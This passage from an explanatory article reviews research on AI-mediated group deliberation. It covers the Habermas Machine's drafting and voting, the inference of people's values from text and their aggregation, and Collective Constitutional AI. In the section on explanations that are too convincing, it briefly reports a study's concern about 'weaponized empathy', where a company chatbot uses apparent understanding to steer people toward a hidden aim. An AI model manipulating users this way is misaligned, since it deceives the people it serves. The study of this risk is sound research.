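| Colin and Ruth | C | B | A |
| Gwen | B | A | C |

If everyone had a single vote, B would come last, because only Gwen puts it first. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. B beats A three to two, with the support of Colin, Ruth and Gwen, and beats C three to two, with the support of Ines, Tomas and Gwen. Under the Schulze method, a draft that beats every other draft always wins, so the machine picks B, the trial.

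Sometimes no draft beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories by the narrowest victory in each. With three drafts in a circle, this has the same effect as ignoring the narrowest victory.

Now suppose the model wrongly predicts that Gwen ranks the statements A, B, C. A then beats both B and C by three to two, so the machine picks A, the statement that backs the charge. The model made 15 pairwise predictions, three for each resident, and 14 were right. Its one mistake changed the result because the group was closely divided, which is when people are most likely to want a mediator.

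*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by most of the same DeepMind researchers, compares a member the model misreads to a voter with a confusing ballot. It warns that the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. It suggests showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, or asking a member a question when a prediction is uncertain. In Gwen's case, one question would have been enough. The members' vote is only a partial safeguard, since they can't choose draft B if they never see it.

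Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule, the Schulze method, so that near-copies of a statement can't distort the result. This matters when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three residents want a trial of a charge and two want no charge, and the machine writes three versions of the trial statement and one statement rejecting the charge. If each resident had one vote, the three supporters of a trial might each pick a different version, and rejection would win with two votes to one for each version. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, so every version of the trial statement beats rejection by three to two, and rejection can't win.

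The 2022 system didn't use rankings. It treated the reward model's scores u₁ to uₙ as amounts of satisfaction and combined them with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the least satisfied members count. At α = 0 the formula gives the average score, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score in the group. Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another has 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The first ranks higher at α = 0, with an average of 5 against 4.4, but the second ranks higher when α is very large, because its lowest score is 4 and the first draft's is 1.

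Bakker and colleagues tried different versions of the formula on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one, even though the choice between versions looks morally important. They suggest that the statements chosen by average score already took account of both sides. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives a different reason to prefer rankings. The formula assumes we can compare the strength of one person's preference with another's, so it could reward people who exaggerate, as Ruth did when she reported −5 instead of −2.

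### Do people prefer the machine's statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators, who weren't professionals, received instructions on how to write a good group statement and a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, without a round of critiques, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

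That is a modest lead over motivated amateurs, and it does not show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were also longer than the amateurs', averaging 126 words against 105, though members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

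There is stronger evidence that the machine uses what people write. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put in more work, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements written with critiques higher, so the critiques must have contained useful information that the opinions lacked.

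### Is it tailored to the group or just well written?

People might like a statement because it reflects their own group's views, or because it is sensible enough that most people would accept it. The AI has learned something about the group only in the first case.

Researchers can test how much each part of the system contributes by removing it and measuring how much worse the system gets, which is called ablation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that in the 2024 ablations, the simulated election did the most to win people's endorsement. In the statistical model Bakker and colleagues used for the 2022 results, however, choosing the best of 16 drafts raised agreement by 0.12 compared with taking a single draft from the same language model. The gap between that single draft and one from a model that had only seen a few examples was larger, at 0.40. The two systems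 used different voting rules and training data, so these results don't contradict each other, but they leave some doubt about how much the predictions about individuals contribute. An election could also help by picking out the best-written draft.

Bakker and colleagues had a better test for this. When the 2022 system wrote a statement for a group of five, it sometimes silently left out one or two of their opinions. All five people then rated the statement. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with it less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, which shouldn't happen if the statements were generic. They rated the quality of the writing about the same, and the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance.

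This shows that the system tailors its statements to the group. The half-point effect is fairly small, but the test probably understates how much the opinions matter. If the system left out Tomas, it would still have Ines's opinion in favour of the charge, and Tomas might be happy with a statement written partly for her. In about half of the discussions, everyone started on the same side. Leaving out someone whose view nobody else shares would be more revealing.

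The system helped groups that started out divided. In 41% of those discussions, at least one of its statements had everyone's support. In another experiment, participants rated both the system's statements and the opinions written by the other members of their group. They rated their favourite statement from the system above even their favourite of those opinions 65% of the time. But the other members hadn't been trying to write something everyone could accept, so this was an easier test for the system than the comparison with the mediators of 2024.

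### Would a newer model do this without training?

Tessler and colleagues also compared their small reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model from 2024. They gave Gemini instructions but no special training, and the small model did better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* attributes this mainly to the small model's training on people's preferences. If that is right, general knowledge of how people argue doesn't fully replace data on which statements they accept.

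The result is two years old, and there seems to be no published repeat with a current model. The closest newer test is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions from people in the US and had AI models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary. A small model trained on these ratings predicted new ones with a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best general-purpose model in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20.

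That supports the 2024 finding, but the small model had an advantage. The researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets, so the small model had trained on ratings about the same ten questions it was tested on. It was also predicting ratings of summaries, and people can find a summary accurate without agreeing with it. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used a small Llama model to score five statements for each of 42 people, based on their written opinions on abortion. The model's scores matched people's own ratings fairly weakly, but the match improved as it received more of what each person had written. So even without training for the task, the model got some information about people's approval from the additional text.

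Other recent studies don't test how well newer models predict people's rankings of statements. For Habermolt, Low and colleagues rebuilt a similar drafting and voting system on the newer Gemini 3 Flash, but they used language models, not people, to judge which version worked best. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* tested recent models with 879 people on a charity task and found no significant improvement in its main group outcome. A direct repeat would be easy because DeepMind has published the opinions and rankings from its experiments. A researcher could use them to test how many rankings a 2026 model predicts correctly.

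### How much weight does the minority get?

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine simply sided with the majority. They used a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they took a sentence such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite, and drew a line between the two. This let them place every opinion and group statement along that line.

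Suppose 0 means rejecting the congestion charge and 1 means supporting it, and the majority's opinions average 0.8 while the minority's average 0.2. Minorities made up 29% of members on average in the experiments, so a statement that gave everyone equal weight would be at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.63. The machine's initial statements gave minorities a weight of 0.29, almost exactly their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement in this example to about 0.58.

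Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, so the minority has more to object to, and the machine then revises the statement towards those objections. They see this as protection against a majority that ignores everyone else. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes it as a tendency to over-weight minorities. Whether it's a fault depends on what the statement is for. A council should prefer the initial statement if it wants to know how residents would vote, but might prefer the revised one if it wants something the losing side could accept.

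We learn less from the test about people's values. A position on the line shows only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so Colin and Ruth would be at the same end. A revised statement could move towards both of them by criticising the charge more strongly, without mentioning low earners or taxes. The line is also a rough measure of yes and no, since where people's opinions fell on it accounted for about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed.

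### Did the groups agree more afterwards?

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a simple position such as "We should lower the voting age to 16". Tessler and colleagues measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group split three to two scores 20, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

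In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statements, and their agreement didn't change. So seeing what others thought doesn't by itself explain the rise in agreement. But the rise may not have required an AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar rise in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. None of these experiments included a group whose members talked to each other.

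Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weeks, so the researchers could see whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't move.

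A record of the members' opinions at the start would therefore be slightly out of date by the end. In the first main experiment, though, participants reported no change in their view in 60% of cases. Yet in 67% of cases, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least a quarter of cases, someone must have reported no change in their view but preferred the machine's wording of it. People can also approve of a statement they partly disagree with. Tessler and colleagues note that someone might endorse it as the fair outcome of a fair process.

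### What has the machine learned?

The personalised reward model has learned to predict, from a person's written opinion on a question, which statements about that question they will like. It does this better than an untrained model could in 2024.

The link isn't tied to particular topics. Tessler and colleagues kept 12 topics out of the training data to test this, and in 2022, people preferred the system's statements to those of simpler systems by about as much on topics it hadn't been trained on as on those it had. But the model always received an opinion on the topic. If the council asked about free buses six months later, Colin would have to write a new paragraph. Nobody trained the model to infer his view on buses from what he wrote about the charge, or tested whether it could.

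*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) has since trained a different kind of model on the Habermas Machine data to learn people's preferences from text. Its tests again use a person's writing to predict which statements they will prefer in the same discussion.

These results, like any forecast of approval, don't show whether the model uses people's reasons or only which side they are on. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" but not wrong.

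### Which tests would show more than approval?

Researchers could test whether a model can predict a person's views on one question from their views on others. Most people in the DeepMind experiments discussed three questions, and the groups in the citizens' assembly discussed nine. A researcher could give a model what someone in the assembly wrote on eight questions and ask it to predict how they would rank the statements on the ninth. The researcher would then replace those eight opinions with a stranger's to see whether the model had learned anything about the person. If the predictions were just as good, the model would be relying on what people in general think about the ninth question.

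It would also help to look only at people on the same side. To tell Colin from Ruth, the model would have to predict that he prefers a draft with a discount for low earners and she prefers one with a matching tax cut. The existing data probably contains few such pairs of drafts, so someone would have to write them.

A third test would remove people's reasons by cutting each opinion down to its position, so that Colin's paragraph became "I oppose the charge", and measure how much worse the model's predictions got. If the predictions were hardly worse, the model wasn't using the reasons. The Llama experiment came close to this when it varied how much of each opinion the model received, but a longer extract can contain a clearer position as well as more reasons.

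The most direct test would replace the opinion with a description of the person's values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), who include several of the Habermas Machine researchers, found in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that written value profiles help predict how individuals differ, beyond what their demographics show. An AI could write such a profile of Colin from his paragraph on the congestion charge, and a second model that had seen only the profile could predict how he would rank statements about free buses. Colin could also read the profile and say whether it was right.

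## Can AI identify the values behind what people say?

To profile Colin's values, an AI has to get from his remarks about care workers and low pay to a more general value, such as a concern for fairness. Liscio and colleagues call this task value inference, and in 2023 they divided it into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a decision. Estimation works out how important each value is to each person. Aggregation combines the individual results into a value system for the group.

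For the congestion charge, identification might produce a list of four values: fairness, clean air, low taxes and reliable transport. Estimation might put fairness first for Colin and low taxes first for Ruth, and aggregation would combine the five residents' priorities into one set. Each step depends on the one before, so if the list omits trust in the council, nobody's profile can include it, and an AI could record Ruth's distrust as a dislike of taxes.

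### Why computation alone isn't enough

An AI could carry out all three steps on a transcript without asking anyone a question, but Liscio and colleagues expect this to work badly. People find it hard to reason about their values and usually leave them implicit, so a transcript may contain little trace of them. A better algorithm couldn't find values that nobody expressed. People's priorities also change over time.

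They propose that software agents help people reflect during the inference. An agent would ask about a particular choice, such as why Gwen liked one proposal and not another, instead of what she values in general. Deliberation also helps, since people learn about their own priorities when they meet others with different ones.

The three steps also help locate mistakes. When Amber, the citizen in the example, turns out to have an unusual value system, her agent looks for the cause. The list may lack a value she cares about, which is a fault in identification. The system may have misread what she did, which is a fault in estimation. Or she may dispute that she differs from the group, in which case someone should recheck the aggregation. If none of these is wrong, Amber simply has unusual priorities, and the system should leave her profile as it is.

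This is a proposal, not an experiment, and it makes success harder to define. If Gwen only works out how much she cares about fairness while answering the agent's question, the AI had no earlier answer to get right. Someone also has to decide when the agent should stop asking. Liscio and colleagues compare this stopping point to the stage in interview research when further interviews add little, but they leave the exact criterion open.

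### A fixed list or a new one for each decision?

Psychologists have drawn up lists of values intended to cover everyone. Shalom Schwartz produced one of the most widely used. A recent version has 19 values, including achievement, tradition and tolerance, and a questionnaire measures each with three questions. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) chose this list for their study of chatbot users because Schwartz claims that it applies across cultures and because people's answers stay fairly stable over their lives. A fixed list also lets researchers compare people who have never discussed the same topic.

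Liscio and colleagues object that such lists are too general for practical decisions and that experts wrote them without actively involving the people affected. Some of the residents' concerns are hard to classify this way. Colin's concern fits Schwartz's value of equality and justice, but Ines's wish for clean air could come under protecting nature or, since she is thinking of her children, caring for the people close to her. Tomas's late bus doesn't obviously fit any value. Ruth's dislike of taxes could count as a wish to control her own life or a wish to be wealthy, and the council would draw different conclusions from each.

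Another approach is to find the values that matter in one context. The data for a 2024 study came from a Dutch consultation on energy policy. Four annotators read the responses and agreed on 18 values. One was "nature and landscape", which covered spoiled horizons and the Frisian countryside. Another was "leadership", meaning that someone should take charge of the move to sustainable energy. A council deciding where to put wind turbines could use both values directly.

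But the more closely a value fits one decision, the less it helps with the next. Knowing that people want to preserve the Frisian landscape is little help in deciding about school meals. To guide decisions the group never discussed, an AI would have to infer how specific values connect to broader ones, and it could get that inference wrong too. It also matters who makes the list. In their earlier method, Liscio and colleagues had a small group of experts identify the values from participants' comments, but they would prefer a representative group of participants to help write the list and update it over time.

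### When people's choices and reasons disagree

Once there is a list of values, the AI has to estimate each person's priorities, and what people choose may point to different values from what they write. Liscio and colleagues (2024) studied a consultation that the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in spring 2020. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. The study used the five values that came up most often: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

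The simplest estimate uses only the points and a table of which values are relevant to which options. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations across all participants mentioned it in support of that option. A person's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to the options it is relevant to. In the study's example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cooperation is relevant to the first, second, third and sixth options, so the participant's score for cooperation is 80.

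A second estimate ignores the points and counts how often each value appears in the person's explanations. The other three combine the two sources:

- The tie-breaking method ranks values by points and uses the explanations only when two values have the same score.
- The correction method changes the table for each person. If someone explains an option with a low-ranked value and doesn't mention a higher-ranked one, the method treats the higher-ranked value as irrelevant to that option for that person.
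- The comparison method looks at explanations of different options. If someone justifies one option by leadership and another by self-determination, it stops counting leadership towards the second option and self-determination towards the first.

Suppose the participant in the example says she gave 30 points to the market option because companies would take charge, which is a point about leadership. The correction method then stops counting those 30 points towards cost-effectiveness and cooperation:

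| Value | Score from points alone | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation falls from second place to fourth, and leadership rises from fourth to third. Cost-effectiveness and nature are now tied, so the tie-breaking method could use her other explanations to rank one above the other. The study also tested all three methods in sequence.

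To check the computer's estimates, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and explanations and decided which of two values mattered more to each person. They didn't see the estimates. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them about 2.6 times as often as the points alone. Counting mentions in the explanations did almost as well as the combined method, so the points added little once the AI had people's reasons.

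That supports using reasons, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%), though these were hard cases because the researchers had picked pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. The evaluators also read the same explanations as the computer, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The study shows that the combined method comes closer to an outsider's judgment of people's values, but not that this judgment is correct.

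The points-based method also had a serious handicap. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it scored 100 for everyone and nobody could rank another value above it. A table that distinguished better between the options might have narrowed the gap.

The choice of method could easily have changed the municipality's conclusions. On average, leadership ranked last when the researchers used only points and first when they used only explanations. Neither result is clearly right. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from people explaining why they wanted the municipality to take the lead, and some of these people may just have been repeating the option's wording.

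### Whom should the AI ask?

When someone's choices conflict with their reasons, the AI may have misread their explanation. The person may also value something without acting on it, or have a different idea of what the option would achieve. An AI could ask which it is, but not every participant will have time for more questions. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed starting with the people whose points and explanations produced the most different rankings.

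They measured the distance between the two rankings by comparing them one pair of values at a time. A pair adds two to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and one if only one ranking has it tied. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for completely reversed ones. In each round, the AI would ask the people whose two rankings were furthest apart whether it had labelled their explanations correctly, and their answers would train it to label everyone else's.

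The researchers simulated this with the labels they already had. The AI started with the labels for 10% of participants and received those for another 39 people in each round. It learned no faster than when the researchers picked people at random or picked the explanations the AI was least sure about.

One reason was that the strategy tended to pick people who had written little. If someone's explanations mention none of the five values, all five tie in that person's ranking, which puts it at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. The average distance in the study was 8. So the AI would often have questioned people because they had said almost nothing, and it learned little from checking its labels on so little text.

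The simulation couldn't test whether these questions help people reflect, which is their more interesting use. If Colin gave most of his points to a plan with no discount for low earners but wrote only about low earners, a facilitator could point this out. He might change his points or explain what the AI had missed. Either response would be useful for his own profile, even if it didn't improve the labelling of other people's explanations.

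### How well can models label values in text?

All of this depends on recognising values in what people write. Researchers usually score this with F1, which combines the share of the AI's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that it finds. Suppose human readers mark ten values in a transcript, and an AI marks eight, six of which match. Then 75% of its labels are correct, it has found 60% of the values, and its F1 is 0.67. The language model that Liscio and colleagues trained on the Dutch explanations reached an F1 of 0.64.

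In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested models on a public collection of arguments that people had labelled with 20 values based on Schwartz's list. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on how the researchers asked. It often did worse when given the definitions of all 20 values at once, and it favoured those near the beginning and end of the list.

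Zhu and colleagues improved on this by combining two models. They trained a small model to label values and explain each label, then ran it five times on every argument. Values that came up nearly every time were accepted automatically. GPT-4o decided only the uncertain ones, about three per argument, and was given only the definitions of those values. This raised the score to 0.69. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that performance depends a lot on how researchers set up the task.

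An F1 of 0.69 still leaves many labels wrong or missing. The same system had an accuracy of 94%, but mostly because few of the 20 values apply to any one argument, so an AI that marked none of them would still be right about most.

Labelling is also easier than estimating someone's priorities, because a label only has to identify the value an argument appeals to, not how much the speaker cares about it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, someone wants to ban human cloning because identical people would cause chaos, and the label is societal security. The person may have no strong view on security in general. Similarly, if Ruth said "I'm all for fairness, but this is just another tax," an AI could correctly label both fairness and low taxes, but the labels wouldn't show which mattered more to her.

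The human labels are also an imperfect standard. For *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, two coders marked the values, tensions between values and points of agreement in six invented discussions. Both marked the same 28 items, but one also marked 43 others and the second a different 13. Treating one coder as the standard for the other gives an F1 of 0.5. The best of the small models in the thesis scored 0.58 against the list that the coders agreed on afterwards.

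The model did not necessarily do better than people. When the coders compared notes, they kept most of the items that only the first coder had found and few of those that only the second had found. On those figures, the first coder's work would have scored about 0.94 against the final list and the second's about 0.57. The second coder had mostly overlooked items and then accepted them after discussion. So a model's score depends heavily on whose reading it is compared with, and a model can score low partly because of labels that a careful reader would accept after discussion.

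### Do people recognise their own values?

People are presumably the best judges of whether an account of their values is accurate. Yun and colleagues asked 20 people to judge what an AI had inferred about them. Participants first chatted with a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, in at least eight sessions over several weeks. They sent it an average of 159 messages about work, friends, games and other topics. Its instructions were to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, then reviewed the AI's account of them in an interview that lasted about two hours.

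In one task, the AI answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about community and individual freedom, and the participant had written the other three as questions they might ask a potential friend. Each participant rated four unlabelled answers to every question. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers that drew on the chats averaged 77%, those that drew only on the questionnaire scores 73%, those from random values 51%, and those from a deliberately opposite character 35%.

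The AI's answers were only slightly better when it had weeks of conversation to draw on than when it had a questionnaire. Part of the difference may be style, because the chats showed the AI how a participant wrote, and the ratings combined how an answer sounded with the position it took. Some participants said an answer expressed exactly what they believed, but in words they would never use. The chats helped most on the question about community and individual freedom, at 79% against 70%, while the questionnaire did just as well on the question about wealth.

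In another task, the AI filled in the questionnaire for each participant based on their chats. It gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and was within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. On freedom of thought, it was within one point 75% of the time, but its agreement with participants was only 0.01 on a measure that adjusts for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If nearly everyone says they value freedom of thought, an AI can get close without being able to tell people apart. It did better on the same measure for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

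The model's mistakes show how easily an inference from conversation can go wrong. It used one man's cheap but good kebab as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. It told a woman who described herself as shy that avoiding shame was very important to her, though she said she didn't really care what others thought. It also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect this bias came from the model's training.

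Some disagreements exposed problems with the questionnaire instead. One woman realised she had misread several questions. Another thought Koreans like her tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale. When the 20 participants compared a chart based on their own answers with one based on the AI's, without knowing which was which, 15 chose their own and five chose the AI's.

### When an explanation is too convincing

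Participants could read the AI's reasoning for each answer, and this sometimes changed their minds. One man had rated national security five out of six, but the AI, answering on his behalf, gave it two because it was "not really something I think about". After reading this, he said it was really true. But he had never discussed national security with the chatbot, so the AI had treated his silence as a lack of interest. The explanation persuaded him even though the chats contained no evidence of whether it was right.

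The same man accepted that his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he hadn't admitted to himself. This may have been a real discovery. Discussion is supposed to help people find out what they value, so a change of mind isn't a sign that something went wrong. But people can agree with an account that is merely persuasive as well as one that is accurate, so his agreement doesn't show whether the account was accurate.

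Yun and colleagues present their results as evidence of what people believed about the AI, not of how well it knew them. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI can understand human values. Even when they could see the reasoning, participants couldn't tell whether an explanation served their interests or some hidden aim. This study had no hidden aim, but a company's chatbot might. Yun and colleagues call it "weaponized empathy" when an AI uses its apparent understanding to steer people.

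The study has clear limits. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the average age was 23. Participants also chatted privately with a friendly chatbot, not in front of their neighbours. A member of a discussion group would usually give an AI much less text, perhaps only a paragraph or two.

Yun and colleagues suggest making explanations harder to accept without thinking. An AI could ask for the person's view before giving its own, give reasons against its conclusion as well as for it, and link each claim to the messages it is based on. With that last feature, the man who cared about national security would have seen that the AI had no messages to link to.

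A facilitator could also show Colin two unlabelled profiles, his own and that of another no voter, such as Ruth, and ask which was his. This would be harder than spotting a deliberately opposite character. If Colin couldn't tell the two apart, his agreement with his own profile would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

### How should five value systems become one?

Even if every profile is right, someone has to combine them. This means combining the values themselves, whereas members using the Habermas Machine vote on statements. Suppose an AI has estimated how much weight each resident gives to fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.9 for both Colin and Ines, 0.8 for Gwen, 0.7 for Tomas and 0.1 for Ruth. We want a single group weight that is as close as possible to all five, and which weight that is depends on how we measure closeness.

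We could minimise the total distance between the group's weight and the members' weights. This gives the middle value, 0.8, where the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 1. Liscio and colleagues call this principle utilitarian and describe the result as the one closest to the majority. Here the result is close to the four people who care a lot about fairness and far from Ruth.

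We could instead minimise the largest distance. This gives 0.5, halfway between the highest weight and the lowest, so nobody is more than 0.4 away. Liscio and colleagues call this egalitarian, because it protects the person furthest from the group. But nobody in the group is close to 0.5, as even the nearest person, Tomas, is at 0.7.

Minimising the sum of the squared distances gives the ordinary average, 0.68. Squaring makes large distances count for more, so Ruth pulls the result towards her, but not as far as under the egalitarian rule. We can think of it as a compromise between the other two principles. Each rule does best by its own measure:

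| Group weight for fairness | Total distance | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (utilitarian) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.68 (compromise) | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (egalitarian) | 1.70 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The residents can't calculate which rule to use, because the choice is about how much the group should give up for its least typical member. Liscio and colleagues point out that people may disagree about this too, and suggest calculating results under several principles. They also want the system to explain its results so that people can object to them.

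The rules also differ in how easily someone can manipulate them. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can greatly change the egalitarian result. If Ruth claimed a weight of 0, the group's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, while the utilitarian result would stay at 0.8. The egalitarian result also depends only on the two most extreme weights, so Gwen's weight could drop from 0.8 to 0.2 without changing it.

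All three rules assume that the members mean the same thing by fairness. If Colin means shares of income and Ines means total amounts, averaging their scores hides the difference. A moral graph, which the next section explains, avoids averaging weights by recording which values people consider wiser in a given situation.

A group may not need a single set of priorities. In 2023, Liscio and colleagues argued that when people fall into natural clusters, a single agreement may not represent any of them, so a system should look for several agreements. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this idea into practice with a clustering algorithm.

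Using two agreements, one at 0.8 for Colin, Ines, Gwen and Tomas and one at 0.1 for Ruth, reduces the total distance from 1 to 0.3 and leaves nobody more than 0.1 from their group's weight. Adding more agreements always allows a closer fit. With one for each distinct view, the distance would be zero, but there would be very little agreement, so the algorithm also has to keep its clusters distinct.

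The council can't give each cluster its own policy, but it can use the two agreements to design a proposal. If it had only a weight of 0.5, it might conclude that the residents care moderately about fairness and offer low earners a small discount that satisfied no one. With the two agreements, it would know that a substantial discount matters to four of the residents and that Ruth needs a different reason to say yes.

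## How could values from a discussion shape an AI's later behaviour?

A council can act directly on a group statement or a set of value profiles, but for a discussion to change how an AI behaves, someone has to turn the results into a form that a model can use. One way is to write principles and train a model to follow them. Another is to build a map of people's values that a model can consult. A more ambitious idea is to train a model on records of the discussion so that it can imitate the participants on new questions.

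Suppose the city is building a chatbot to answer questions about the congestion charge, and the five residents discuss what it should tell people who ask how to vote. Colin wants it to mention what the charge would cost people on low wages. Ruth doesn't want a council chatbot to lecture her. The chatbot will also get thousands of questions that the residents didn't discuss.

### From votes to written principles

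Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. These judgments replace some of the human ratings used as training data in RLHF. The principles are in ordinary language, so members of the public can help write them.

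In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the views of 1,002 US adults to write rules for training a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, knowing how the results would be used.

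The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC):

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

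If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 97% of the larger group and 66% of the smaller one agree with another statement, it scores only 0.97 × 0.66, or 0.64, even though about as many people support it overall.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution had that many ideas, and a similar constitution was more likely to work with the existing training method. They then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

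*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The GAC score stops the larger group from overriding the smaller one, but it protects only minorities that show up as a group in the voting. A statement that one in ten people in each group strongly objects to still scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

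### Did the public's principles change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described what an AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

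The two models scored about equally well on language and maths tests, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer when the evidence was clear. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

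On a test based on opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Training on public input made the model's answers less like the public's own, which is reasonable if people want an AI to be more impartial than they are. The result also shows why a developer shouldn't treat a participant's own political opinions as instructions for a chatbot.

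None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The best evidence in the 2024 study is that the two models' behaviour differed in ways that matched the differences between their constitutions, including a comparatively large drop in disability bias.

This method records what people agreed on but not why. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" by treating agreement as a pattern for a computer to find, when people used to reach it by talking. For example, Colin and Ruth might both vote for "The chatbot should be fair", Colin because he thinks it should mention low earners and Ruth because she thinks it shouldn't take sides. The constitution also doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict, so this is left to the model, even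 though the residents' discussion would have been largely about such conflicts.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make a similar complaint. They note that the statements with broad support on Polis included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They propose a moral graph instead, a map of values with arrows pointing from each value to ones that people consider wiser in a particular context.

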